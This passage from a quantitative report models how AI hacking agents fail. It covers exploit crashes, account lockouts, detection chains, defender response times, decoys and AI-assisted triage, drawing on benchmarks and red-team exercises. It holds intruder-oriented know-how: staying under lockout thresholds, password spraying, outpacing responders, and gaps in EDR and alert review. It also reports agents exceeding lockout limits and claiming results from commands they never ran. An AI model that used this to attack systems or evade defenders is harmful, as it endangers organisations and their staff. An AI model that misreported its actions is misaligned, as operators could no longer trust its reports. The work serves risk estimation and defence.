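More importantly, the agent had practised on the same version the researchers used for the test. It could crash its virtual phone any number of times, and the trials covered only exploits that had already worked. When the agent adapted nine of the exploits to real Pixel phones, it succeeded in 12 of 14 trials. Both failures involved the same flaw, on a phone model with different timing.

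Several studies suggest that an agent with no copy to practise on would crash many targets, because triggering a memory error is much easier than controlling the result. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents 100 vulnerable programs without their source code, together with the patched versions. The best agent triggered the flaw in 88 and exploited 20. On the 22 programs that at least one agent exploited, the three agents only managed a crash on 2, 13 and 17.

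The gap is similar for other kinds of software. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. It crashed the machine with 18 of them and gained full control with eight. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Publicly available models often crashed V8 but almost never gained full control, while Mythos Preview gained full control with 18 of the flaws.

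The agents were experimenting, and a crash was often a sign of progress, so none of these figures are crash rates for attacks on live targets. In ExploitGym, for instance, an agent can ask for the target to be reset to a clean state after any failed attempt. But the results show that an unfinished exploit for a memory error tends to be a reliable way to crash the program. An agent that has to finish developing an exploit on the live target could have a crash rate far above 10%. The pump company's manuals service may run free software that anyone can download and test, but custom factory equipment would be much harder to copy.

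An agent can also fail for reasons unconnected to the exploit. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one agent five times on 25 Linux tasks, each time with code that already triggered the flaw. It solved 8 to 13 tasks per run, and 21 different tasks across the five runs. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Galip T. (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a decoy server with a practice web shop and two other vulnerable services. Depending on the model, 25 to 85 of the 100 runs fully succeeded. Runs failed mainly because the model stopped too soon, ran out of steps or lost its connection to the company hosting it. The models were small or old by current standards, so the success rates matter less than the causes of failure. Such failures leave the target intact and belong in r, so setting f to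 one minus the success rate makes it much too high.

Some evidence suggests that better models write safer exploits as well as more of them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe a V8 flaw for which the public exploits all relied partly on chance. One of those exploits must still have been fairly reliable, since Lee and Yun (2024), in *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, presented it as an entry to a Google bounty programme that requires a success rate above 80%. Mythos Preview wrote a version that worked almost every time, using an approach that, according to Bugcrowd, human experts had dismissed as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues note that stability is valuable because an attacker may get only one attempt. This is a single example, but it is another reason not to raise s for a newer model while keeping the old f.

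### What follows a crash

In the mildest case, the program or machine restarts and the intruder tries again. Many current services restart automatically. A crash can even help the intruder. Rapid7's *10 hottest metasploit exploit and auxiliary modules in april* (2012) includes a Windows 2000 exploit whose failed attempts tended to reboot the target, after which the next attempt always worked.

Staff who investigate a longer outage may well blame a fault rather than an attack. This seems to have helped the US National Security Agency (NSA), which developed an exploit for Windows file sharing called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the exploit had crashed so many computers that NSA staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes. The agency improved it and went on using it for more than five years. A group called the Shadow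 Brokers leaked the exploit in April 2017, and no public account traces the leak to a crashed target.

This suggests that an intruder can cause many crashes without losing a valuable tool. But the evidence is weak because a government that discovered the NSA in its network might not have disclosed it. The NSA also had unusual skill and could choose its targets carefully.

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used Triton, malicious software designed to reprogram the safety system that shuts down a plant when conditions become dangerous. In June, their activity tripped the safety system and caused a shutdown, which the plant and its supplier treated as an equipment problem. The same thing happened in August, and this time investigators found the malicious software.

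The first shutdown therefore did little harm to the intruders' operation, but the second exposed their tool and lost them the target. The campaign continued, and US prosecutors later alleged that members of the group tried to get into the systems of an American refinery company in 2018. The first investigation missed the attack even though an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant gets more attention than most crashed services would.

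Crashes revealed an attack that used BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont ran a network of honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers, which began crashing on 23 October 2019. He drew attention to the crashes on 2 November. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, examined the memory of a crashed machine and found code that tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Microsoft, which collects crash reports from Windows computers, found that remote desktop service crashes had risen from about 10 a day to about 100 a day in September, when a public version of the exploit appeared.

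A honeypot has no ordinary users, so a crash there has fewer innocent explanations than it would on a company's server. Even so, about ten days passed before anyone identified the cause. The miners had many other machines to attack, so losing a few decoys hardly mattered to them. However, having a tool exposed can matter a great deal to attackers who use it against many targets.

We can't estimate from these cases how often a crash leads to discovery, because we hear about crashes that led to investigations but almost never about those that ended with an administrator restarting a server. We also can't use them to calculate an error rate for human intruders to compare with that of AI agents. AI agents have caused outages too, including the July 2026 server outage caused by OpenAI's agents.

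### Setting f for an exploit step

Let k be the chance that one attempt causes a crash, and L the chance that a crash leads to a lasting loss. Then the crash part of f is:

f = k × L

An estimate of k can start with the type of flaw. For an exploit that Metasploit would rank as excellent, k is close to zero. For kernel memory errors, the averages from Zeng and colleagues suggest 3% to 15% for a well-tuned exploit, 20% to 46% for an exploit as published, and 48% to 74% for one without tuning. An agent that can practise on an exact copy of the target probably belongs near the low end. A poor match between exploit and target should raise k, even if the exploit has worked reliably elsewhere.

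L is more of a judgement. One way to make it less arbitrary is to list what could happen after a crash, then estimate how likely each outcome is and how often it would stop the intruder from reaching the goal. The numbers below, for the pump company's manuals service, are invented.

| After the crash | Chance | Chance that the agent loses the drawings for good | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service restarts by itself | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
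| An administrator restarts it and blames a fault | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Someone investigates the crash as a possible attack | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Total (L) | 100% | | 10.9% |

The 20% in the second row allows for an administrator who doesn't suspect an attack but installs the overdue updates while restarting the service, which removes the flaw. The loss in the third row isn't certain because the agent might find another way in before the investigation finishes.

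Suppose that an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, crashes the service 15% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Then f is 0.15 × 0.109, or about 0.016, and the agent's chance of eventually passing the step is 0.80/0.816, or 98%. If every crash were irrecoverable, the chance would be 0.80/0.95, or 84%. The agent's chance of passing four such steps would then be 50%, rather than 92%.

L will usually be the more uncertain of the two numbers, so it makes sense to try a range of values. The agent in this example passes the step 99.6% of the time if L is 2%, and 91% of the time if L is 50%. L should be higher for a kernel exploit if the agent's foothold would not survive a restart, and lower if the agent has other footholds. It should also be higher where someone routinely examines crash reports, or where an outage would halt the business.

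L is also likely to rise with each crash, because an administrator may ignore one unexplained restart but probably not a fourth in the same afternoon. Suppose that L is 10% for the first crash, 30% for the second, 60% for the third and 100% for the fourth, and that every failed attempt causes a crash. An exploit that works 85% of the time, the average for tuned exploits on busy machines, still gets the agent through the step 98% of the time. An exploit that works 26% of the time, the average without tuning, gets it through 55% of the time, compared with 78% if L stayed at 10%.

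The chance of a crash can change between attempts too. The BlueKeep exploit crashed Beaumont's honeypots because it was incompatible with an unrelated security patch, so retrying wouldn't have helped. Suppose that an exploit is compatible with 80% of targets and crashes them 5% of the time, but always crashes the other 20%. The chance of a crash on the first attempt is 24%. After one crash, there is an 83% chance that the target is incompatible, so the chance that a second attempt also crashes it is 84%. Using 24% for both attempts would greatly understate the risk of a retry.

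## Account lockouts and limited login attempts

Lockouts are easier to predict than crashes because an administrator sets the rules in advance. The threshold is the number of failed logins that locks an account, the counting window is how long a failed login counts toward that threshold, and the duration is how long the lock lasts. If the pump company sets the threshold to five and the other two to 15 minutes, an agent that makes its fifth wrong guess at the engineer's password at 2:01 a.m. can't log in to that account until 2:16, even with the right password. If it stops after four wrong guesses and waits 15 minutes, the count returns to zero.

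### What the published settings allow

Most companies manage their Windows accounts through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what across a network. An older edition of Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* gives the default threshold for these accounts as zero, which means that they never lock unless an administrator chooses a number. Microsoft recommends a stricter threshold, which it lowered from 10 failed logins to three in *Windows Server 2025, security baseline* (Munck, 2025). Microsoft's *KB5020282—Account lockout available for built-in local administrators* (2022) describes looser settings that new Windows computers apply to their own local accounts.

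The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, recommends locking accounts after five or fewer failed logins, a rule the security company Tenable lists as *Ensure 'Account lockout threshold' is set to '5 or fewer'*. The US defence rule for Windows Server 2025 sets the limit at three or fewer, according to STIG Viewer (2026). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set only a maximum, and agencies may choose a lower limit.

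| Where the setting applies | Failures allowed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Active Directory default | No limit | No lock |
| New Windows computers since October 2022 | 10 within 10 minutes | A 10-minute lock |
| Microsoft's baseline for Windows Server 2025 | 3, with a 15-minute window | A 15-minute lock |
| Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login service, by default | 10, or 3 for US government customers | A 60-second lock, and another if the next login fails |
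| US defence rule for Windows Server 2025 | 3 or fewer | A lock of at least 15 minutes, or until an administrator lifts it |
| NIST ceiling | 100 in a row | The password or device stops working until the user registers it again |

Lockout policies vary so widely that an estimator should find out which one a target uses before estimating anything else about password guessing. An organisation that never changed the Active Directory default gives an intruder unlimited guesses at its employees' accounts, at least until someone notices the attempts.

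### From free retries to a fixed budget

Let g be the chance that one guess is right, and k the number of guesses before the account locks. The chance of getting in is:

1 − (1 − g)ᵏ

The earlier formula for harmless retries applies here, except that the administrator chooses the number of tries. If g is 2%, the agent has a 6% chance of succeeding in three guesses, 10% in five and 18% in ten. The earlier coding agent, which fixed a bug once in twenty tries, would have had a 23% chance of fixing it if limited to five.

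The formula is reliable only for small k. Each wrong guess rules out a password, and a sensible guesser tries the most likely passwords first, so g falls as the guesses go on. It couldn't stay at 2% beyond 50 guesses, because 50 different passwords with a 2% chance each would cover every possibility. At NIST's ceiling of 100 guesses the formula gives 87%, which is meaningless for a password. The formula works better for the six-digit codes that some login systems send or generate, where g is one in a million and 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

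An agent may also get fewer guesses than the threshold. The engineer's typing mistakes and automatic retries both count towards it. A newer edition of Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* warns that the login protocol, or a program whose connection keeps dropping, can repeat a failed login automatically. If each guess produces two login attempts, a threshold of five allows only three different passwords, and the agent's chance of success falls from 10% to 6%.

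However, the limit on wrong guesses applies to each account separately. If a very common password has a 0.1% chance of being right for any given employee, trying it once on each of the pump company's 800 accounts has a 55% chance of opening at least one, and locks none. Penetration testers call this password spraying. It helps only if almost any account would be useful, and it leaves failed logins throughout the company's records. If the agent needs the one account that can open the file server, it still has only five guesses.

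Lockouts also have no effect on guesses made outside the login system. An intruder that has copied passwords in scrambled form can keep testing guesses against them on its own computers without being locked out.

### Whether a lockout is irrecoverable

An account lockout is usually recoverable for an intruder who can wait, because each time the lock expires they get a new set of guesses. NIST's requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, explain that automatic lockouts are mostly temporary because permanent ones would let anybody shut employees out by typing wrong passwords. ThreatDown's *Microsoft clamps down on RDP brute-force attacks in Windows 11* describes a test in which the security company shut attackers out for five minutes after five wrong passwords. No single ban ended the attack. The attackers kept coming back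 for days and collected about 150 bans a day, or roughly 750 guesses. The limit still slowed them down a great deal, and ThreatDown argues that this can be enough to make attackers leave with nothing.

The lasting harm comes from how people respond to the lock. The engineer may never notice a lock that lasts from 2:00 to 2:15 a.m., but if the account locks at 9 a.m., the engineer calls the IT desk, where the most likely explanation is a forgotten password or a phone that still has the old one. The desk may unlock the account, which lets the agent guess again. It may instead reset the password, which makes everything the agent has learned about the old one useless. Or someone may trace the failed logins to the web server.

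Whether anyone complains about a lockout also depends on the system. Entra ID counts failed logins from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, according to Microsoft's *Configure smart lockout thresholds*, so an attacker guessing from abroad can be locked out while the employee keeps logging in from the office. That makes a complaint less likely, but software can still detect the lockouts. Elastic's prebuilt rule *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected* checks every 15 minutes and raises a high-severity alert if it finds a large number of login failures caused by locked accounts.

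As with crashes, let L be the chance that one lock causes a lasting loss, which here means the agent can never try the account again. Suppose the agent will use up to three budgets of five guesses, waiting for the lock to expire each time, with g still at 2%. Each budget has a 9.6% chance of success, and the agent gets another only if the previous lock caused no lasting loss.

| L | Chance of getting into the account within three budgets |
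|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% |

If L is 10%, treating every lock as final would therefore understate the agent's chances by more than half. But this error matters less than its size suggests, because guessing is a poor way to gain access even when locks have no consequences.

The larger risk is to the rest of the intrusion. If there is a 5% chance that a lock leads staff to find and evict the agent, using all five guesses carries about a 4.5% chance of losing the drawings and a 9.6% chance of opening the account. Nearly all of that risk comes from the fifth guess, which adds less than two percentage points to the chance of success. The first four have a 7.8% chance of success and can't lock the account unless someone else has added to the count. For a login step, f therefore depends heavily on whether the agent knows the lockout policy and keeps to it.

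### Losses that waiting does not repair

Estimators should keep lockouts separate from three other things that stop a login from working.

| What happened | What the agent needs in order to use the account again |
|---|---|
| The account locked | Time, or an administrator who unlocks it |
| Someone reset the password | The new password |
| Someone revoked a key or other credential | A different valid credential |
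| Someone disabled the account | Nothing will work unless staff enable it again |

Resetting or revoking a credential makes it permanently unusable, and disabling an account is normally final too. None of these happens just because time has passed, so they often mean that someone has become suspicious. However, NIST also requires systems to disable a password or device automatically after 100 consecutive failures, and waiting doesn't restore it.

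All four may look like the same failed login to an agent. An agent that assumes a lock and waits 15 minutes loses little if it is wrong. But an analyst can't tell from a log entry of "login failed, retry later" whether the error was retryable, and may understate f by counting it as r.

### Conficker's mass lockouts

Hundreds of accounts locking at once are much stronger evidence of an intruder than a single lockout. Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, caused lockouts on that scale. From the end of December, a new version also tried a built-in list of common passwords on other machines on the same network. At a company with a lockout policy, one infected computer could lock out many employees, and Microsoft's support article on the worm listed triggered lockout policies among the symptoms of infection.

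The Conficker worm lost only individual targets to account lockouts. Staff who recognised the symptom could disconnect and clean the infected machines, but the worm went on to infect millions of computers elsewhere. Conficker also followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent can read a lockout policy and change its plan. The useful comparison is therefore with what agents do when nobody has told them to be careful.

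### What AI agents have done

Most of the evidence comes from one practice network, Game of Active Directory, which has five Windows servers and many deliberate weaknesses. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) gave an agent six two-hour runs on this network. OpenAI's o1 made the plans and GPT-4o wrote the commands. The agent took over at least one account in every run. In one run, it divided its list of users into smaller groups and spread its password guesses among other work to avoid lockouts. When the agent detected a locked account, it commonly noted in its plan to try that account again later.

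The agent treated lockouts as retryable, which was correct on this network because the simulated users don't report lockouts to an IT desk. It was also following its prompt, which told it to avoid lockouts. *AEGIS* (2026), which reused the same agent in a different study, kept that instruction. Happe and Cito's replication report, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), advises rebuilding the network after every run because the agent's actions are destructive. Rebuilding also removes any damage to accounts before the next run.

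*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested three Claude Opus models on the same practice network, with and without a control program. Without the program, each model issued at least one command that would have locked an account in a working company. Opus 4.8, the newest of the three, made four rounds of guesses that exceeded the lockout threshold. The program required the agent to read the lockout policy before guessing passwords. It slowed Opus 4.8's guessing three times and never needed to block it.

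This suggests that a simple check can prevent most lockouts, which would make it one of the easiest ways to lower f. But the test was small and was run by the developer of the control program, whose run counts are inconsistent. He describes three direct runs per model in the method but counts nine in the analysis of failures. Calculating a rate from the four excessive attempts would also require the total number of attempts.

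An agent can also use up its allowed login attempts without deliberately guessing. Among the direct runs, dos Santos counted 30 cases in which a model labelled a credential valid because it looked right, without testing it. In 14 others, the model described the output it expected from a command it had never run, including, in one example, a scrambled password it claimed to have obtained. A false credential becomes a problem when the agent tries it on several machines, because failures with one Active Directory account all count towards the same lockout threshold.

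Forgetting can also cause failed logins. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs by five agent systems and attributed 18% of them to lost context, including cases where the agent found a credential early on but no longer had it when it tried to log in. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may forget less. The researchers' own system stores facts such as credentials outside the model.

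The 35.9% of commands that Happe and Cito classed as invalid is a poor guide to the risk of lockout. Many of those commands failed on the agent's own machine, including some that gave a password-cracking program placeholder text instead of the scrambled password. Such errors never reach a login system and belong in r. The finding that many security tools report a wrong password as a network error is more worrying for the intruder, because an agent that acts on that message may send the same login again, using up another attempt each time.

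This evidence is too thin to support a rate of lockouts per login. A better estimate starts from the target's lockout policy and whether the agent has a check that enforces it. With a working check, the chance of a lock at a guessing step should be close to zero. Without one, it is safer to assume that the agent will use the whole budget. At g = 2% and k = 5, that gives a 90% chance of a lock, which is then multiplied by L. For an agent logging in with credentials it has already tested, lockouts hardly matter, and the chance that someone revokes those credentials matters much more.

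## Noisy actions, alerts and the speed of the defenders' response

Unlike a crash or a lockout, a noisy action can work as intended and still end the intrusion, because it leaves traces that a defender notices. For these actions, f depends more on the defenders than on the agent, and it varies widely between organisations.

### From one scan to an eviction

The agent's scan of the pump company's internal network will stop it from getting the drawings only if five things happen in sequence. The percentages in the table are invented, and each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

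| Link | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The company's systems record the scan | 90% | 90% |
| The record raises an alert | 50% | 45% |
| Someone investigates the alert | 20% | 9% |
| The investigator recognises an intrusion | 50% | 4.5% |
| Staff remove the agent from every machine and account it could use | 60% | 2.7% |

One scan therefore has a 2.7% chance of leading to eviction, given enough time. If the agent takes 20 independent, equally noisy actions, the chance that at least one leads to eviction is 1 − 0.973²⁰, or 42%.

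Defenders can notice an attempt whether or not it works, so this risk lowers both s and r. Take the earlier agent with s = 0.60, r = 0.35 and f = 0.05, and suppose its f did not account for noise. Adding a 2.7% chance of eviction to every attempt cuts the agent's chance of completing 20 steps from 20% to 9%.

The product can't be higher than its smallest factor. Perfect recording would raise the 2.7% only to 3%, while investigating every alert would raise it to 13.5%. We can therefore infer little about f from the fact that a company has bought good monitoring software unless we also know who reads the alerts.

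### Where the chain breaks

Some machines record very little. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google subsidiary's investigations of break-ins during 2025, describes intruders who establish themselves on network devices and virtualisation servers that can't run the usual monitoring software. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, but intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM back door lasted 393 days on average.

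On ordinary computers, most alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches what programs do and can sometimes block them. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) brings together several studies of what EDR misses. Virkud and colleagues found that the detection rules of three EDR suppliers covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK, and that having a rule for a technique didn't guarantee that the software would catch every real attack that used it. Karantzas and Patsakis ran four simulated attacks against 11 commercial products, and most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

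These results make 50% a reasonable starting point for the alert link. It is only a starting point because the coverage figures give every technique equal weight, and suppliers have probably covered crude network scans better than subtler techniques.

The investigation step is often much weaker. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about two to 13 a day, were related to a real attack. Checking 24,000 alerts at one minute each would take 50 analysts a full working day.

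The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams, groups that attack an organisation to test its defences. In 2023 one of them spent five months inside a federal agency without the security team noticing. According to CISA (2024), the agency's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software had quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the one in its first phishing email, but staff didn't always review EDR alerts as part of their daily work. A bug in the red team's software once sent out 8 GB of traffic in an afternoon. The agency's tools didn't classify the traffic as anomalous, so a mistake that might have been irrecoverable elsewhere had no consequences for the red team.

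The same test shows how the last two links can fail. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour, but the security team didn't know about this. The red team could see the administrators searching, so it re-established its access elsewhere and carried on.

### Provoking a response on purpose

CISA has also made noise deliberately to measure the steps from action to alert to response. CISA (2023) describes a three-month test at a large infrastructure organisation that it considered mature in security. The red team reached several of the organisation's sites undetected, then took 13 actions meant to provoke a response.

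Ten of the 13 actions drew no reported reaction, including a port scan, the transfer of 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside system and the locking of several administrators' accounts. Mass lockouts like those Conficker caused reveal an intruder only if somebody looks at them. Antivirus software removed one malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. Defenders isolated a machine only once, when the team was collecting information about every account and computer on the network.

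One isolation in 13 actions is about 8%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 36%. The figure may also be too low for organisations in general, because this organisation had already missed the same intruders for weeks.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a similar test with more mixed results. The team lost some access because of at least three of the provocations. When it tried to send out 1 GB of data, a proxy server probably blocked the first attempt, but the second succeeded. The organisation cut off the machine hours later, after the data had gone. The organisation had an alert for new administrator accounts, but somebody had disabled it.

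That organisation also shows how hard it can be to remove intruders after defenders have recognised an intrusion. Its staff started hunting after CISA told them about the flaw the team had used to get in. Over several weeks they cut the team's access back to four machines, yet the team still reached some of the sensitive systems. Removing it from one server would have meant downtime on hundreds of others. The 60% in the pump company's last link may therefore be too high.

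CISA published a comparison of two more organisations in August 2026. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) reports that the government organisation's staff didn't respond to the low- and medium-severity alerts they received about the red team. Thousands of false alerts, some rated more severe, had hidden the real ones. Defenders at the water organisation took two, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate the three computers that the team had entered.

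CISA then asked contacts at the water organisation to give the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The team reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before defenders detected it again, this time near the industrial equipment. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that the team took full control of the domain, the system that governs logins, at both organisations. Defenders who are excellent at catching one kind of entry can be much weaker further inside, so an estimator shouldn't apply the detection rate at entry to every later step.

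These results come from a handful of organisations, and CISA may prefer to publish tests with a clear lesson. Its teams are also skilled at staying quiet when they want to. A clumsy AI agent's activity would probably look more like the teams' provocations than like their quiet work in the months before.

### When weak signs add up

The 42% chance of eviction over 20 actions is correct only if the risk from each action is independent of the others. In practice, a company that ignores alerts on Monday will probably ignore them on Tuesday. Suppose that half of all companies never investigate an alert and the other half investigate 40% of them, so the average is still 20%. The chance of eviction over 20 actions is then zero in the first group and 67% in the second, or about 34% on average.

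When somebody does look, the signs reinforce each other. Under Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma, a single sign can start a response, but most single signs are too weak for that. Yang and colleagues found that only one alert in 10,000 was real. If each further sign on the same machine is ten times as likely during an intrusion as during innocent work, two further signs raise the chance of a real intrusion to about 1%, four to 50% and five to 91%.

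A factor of ten is probably too high for many signs, because an administrator doing maintenance can produce several of them at once. If each sign were only three times as likely during an intrusion, it would take nine of them to make an intrusion more likely than not.

Security software often fails to make these connections. Prinos and Brush cite Shen and colleagues, who examined 16,400 detection results from 37 suppliers and found that EDR products split multi-step attacks into single-step alerts that don't justify action on their own. Mandiant advises defenders to spend less effort reviewing individual alerts and more correlating events.

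Alert correlation raises f, the chance that a noisy action leads to the intruder's eviction, with each such action. Suppose the first noisy action has a 1% chance of leading to eviction and the chance doubles each time, to 16% for the fifth. The chance of eviction over all five is then 28%, compared with 5% if each action had a 1% chance.

Prinos and Brush repeatedly attacked a small practice network in their laboratory with NodeZero, an automated penetration tester, while Microsoft's Defender XDR protected it. Alerts left over from earlier runs raised the machines' risk scores, and Defender began to isolate machines, restrict accounts and stop NodeZero's actions. Several runs in a row produced almost nothing. They had to clear the old alerts and reset the scores between runs, so their later runs show how Defender responds to an intruder when there are no earlier alerts.

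### A race against the response

Even an alert that will certainly lead to eviction leaves the intruder some time. Suppose that responders take m hours on average to remove the intruder after an alert, and that the response is equally likely to arrive in any hour, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Response times then follow an exponential distribution, and an intruder who needs t more hours finishes first with probability:

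e^(−t/m)

| Average response time | 30 minutes left | 4 hours left | 3 weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 hour | 61% | 2% | Almost 0 |
| 24 hours | 98% | 85% | Almost 0 |
| 2 weeks | 99.9% | 99% | 22% |

If defenders take 24 hours on average to respond, an agent that needs four more hours to copy the drawings has about an 85% chance of finishing, while one that needs three more weeks has less than a one-in-a-billion chance.

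To get f for a noisy action, let q be the chance that the action would eventually lead to eviction. Then:

f = q × (1 − e^(−t/m))

With m = 24 and the scan's q of 2.7%, f is 0.4% if the agent has four hours of work left and 2.7% if it has three weeks left. The same noise is therefore several times more dangerous early in a long intrusion than near the end of a short one, so any estimate of f has to account for how much work remains after each noisy step.

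Most defenders respond too slowly to stop a quick theft, and even a good investigation the next morning won't undo it. Working faster helps the intruder most against fast defenders. If an AI agent does four hours of a person's work in 30 minutes, its chance of finishing rises from 85% to 98% against defenders who take a day to respond, but from 2% to 61% against those who take an hour. Working that fast may also make more noise, which would cancel part of the gain.

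Criminals have already shortened some of these windows without much help from AI. Some groups break into networks and pass the access to others, who then deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Defenders who take four hours on average to respond would have had an 86% chance of responding before an eight-hour hand-off, but they have almost no chance of responding within 22 seconds.

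A long espionage operation can't depend on finishing before defenders respond. An intruder who stays for months has to set off few alerts, or be in a network where alerts rarely lead to eviction. If intruders set off one alert a day and each alert has a 2.7% chance of leading to eviction, half of them would be evicted within about 25 days. For half to last four months, the chance per alert would have to be about 0.6%.

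### What dwell times measure

Mandiant found a median dwell time of 122 days, or about four months, in its espionage cases. The median was the same in cases where North Koreans had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Across all its 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

None of these figures can be used as m in the race formula, because dwell time starts when the intruder enters, perhaps long before the first alert, and ends at discovery, which may come weeks before eviction. Intruders also sometimes end dwell time themselves by announcing their presence, as they did in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% in 2024, and outsiders told them in 34%.

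Mandiant's sample is missing the longest dwell times, because companies don't hire investigators for intrusions that nobody has found. It is also missing many of the shortest, because a company that isolates an infected laptop after ten minutes probably doesn't call Mandiant.

A single constant rate of discovery can't fit even the cases in the sample. If the rate were constant and the median were 14 days, only about one intrusion in 420 would last at least 122 days, yet half of the espionage cases lasted that long. Intruders and networks differ too much for one rate to describe them all, as in the earlier example of lax and strict networks.

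Averages can also mislead about m. If a company's software deals with half of its alerts in about ten minutes and the other half wait two weeks for a person, the average is about a week, which would give a four-hour theft a 98% chance of success. The real chance is 49%, because the fast responses would stop nearly every theft that triggered one. For short intrusions, the useful figure is the share of alerts that get a response within minutes or hours.

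The exponential assumption also fails when defenders work only office hours, because an alert at 2 a.m. on Saturday may have no chance of a response until Monday. An alert's age matters as well, since one that has gone unread for a month will probably stay unread.

### Decoys

A decoy is an account, file or machine that defenders set up so that only an intruder has a reason to touch it. CISA's 2023 advice to the infrastructure organisation included creating decoy service accounts (accounts normally used by programs) to reveal attempts to crack passwords.

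Decoys improve the defenders' chances at several steps. If the agent uses a decoy account at the pump company, the system will almost certainly record it, and an analyst has a good reason to open that alert before thousands of others. Suppose that the chances are 100% for the record, 95% for the alert, 80% for the investigation and 90% for recognition, while the chance of removal stays at 60%. The product is 41%, about 15 times the figure for the scan.

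The risk of eviction then depends heavily on how many things the agent touches. If it finds 20 sets of credentials, two of which are decoys, it has a 10% chance of hitting a decoy when it tries one at random and a 45% chance when it tries five. Multiplying that 45% by the 41% gives a risk of eviction of just under 20%. An agent that tests every credential it finds will hit both decoys. An estimate that takes f from ordinary logins leaves out the risk from decoys.

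Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend decoy systems designed specifically for AI attackers. They say very little is known about how such agents behave, and the decoys would also help researchers learn more. The idea is still at an early stage, and they want governments and philanthropists to fund research into the design.

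Decoys still need someone to watch them, as the slow discovery of the BlueKeep attack showed. They may also become less reliable as companies let their own AI agents search shared files, since a harmless agent searching thoroughly could open a decoy.

### AI-assisted triage and response

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend using AI to filter, rank and interpret alerts. This would strengthen investigation, the weakest link in the pump company example. If software examined every alert and recognised intrusions as reliably as the analysts do, the chance of eviction per scan would rise from 2.7% to 13.5%, and the chance over 20 independent actions from 42% to about 95%. If the software were only half as likely as the analysts to recognise an intrusion, the chance over 20 actions would still be 75%.

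That fits the report's claim that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success, because small gains compound over a long intrusion. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect AI attackers to be harder to detect. AI agents can vary their behaviour more than conventional attack programs, blend in with legitimate AI tools and spread their work over several models. An attacker with many agents could also attack thousands of targets at once, leaving human responders with more incidents than they can handle.

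Responding automatically would reduce m from hours to minutes, but acting on a false alert damages the organisation being protected. If there are 24,000 alerts a day and 0.01% of them are real, software that wrongly acts on one in 1,000 false alerts would disrupt legitimate work 24 times a day, while only two or three alerts a day would be real.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated employees. An automated attacker had two hours, and each defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. A simple rule-based defender stopped the attacker but was very disruptive because it acted on every alert. One defender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator) also stopped the attack,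 at a lower combined cost. Five people with experience in reading logs had the lowest costs and handled false alerts better than any automated defender.

These were small, specialised programs rather than large language models, so the results don't show how well current AI models would do. Acting on a false alert would still do harm, though, which gives companies a reason to limit automation. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to run a new Defender policy for 30 days in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and to add exceptions before letting it block anything.

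Companies can reasonably allow faster responses on some machines than on others. The pump company might let software isolate an engineer's laptop at once but require a person's approval to disconnect the file server, because hundreds of employees need it. Suppose the agent has 30 minutes of work left after an alert. It would have a 5% chance of finishing from the laptop if isolation took an average of ten minutes, and a 98% chance from the server if approval and removal took an average of a day.

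## What tests of AI agents measure and what they leave out

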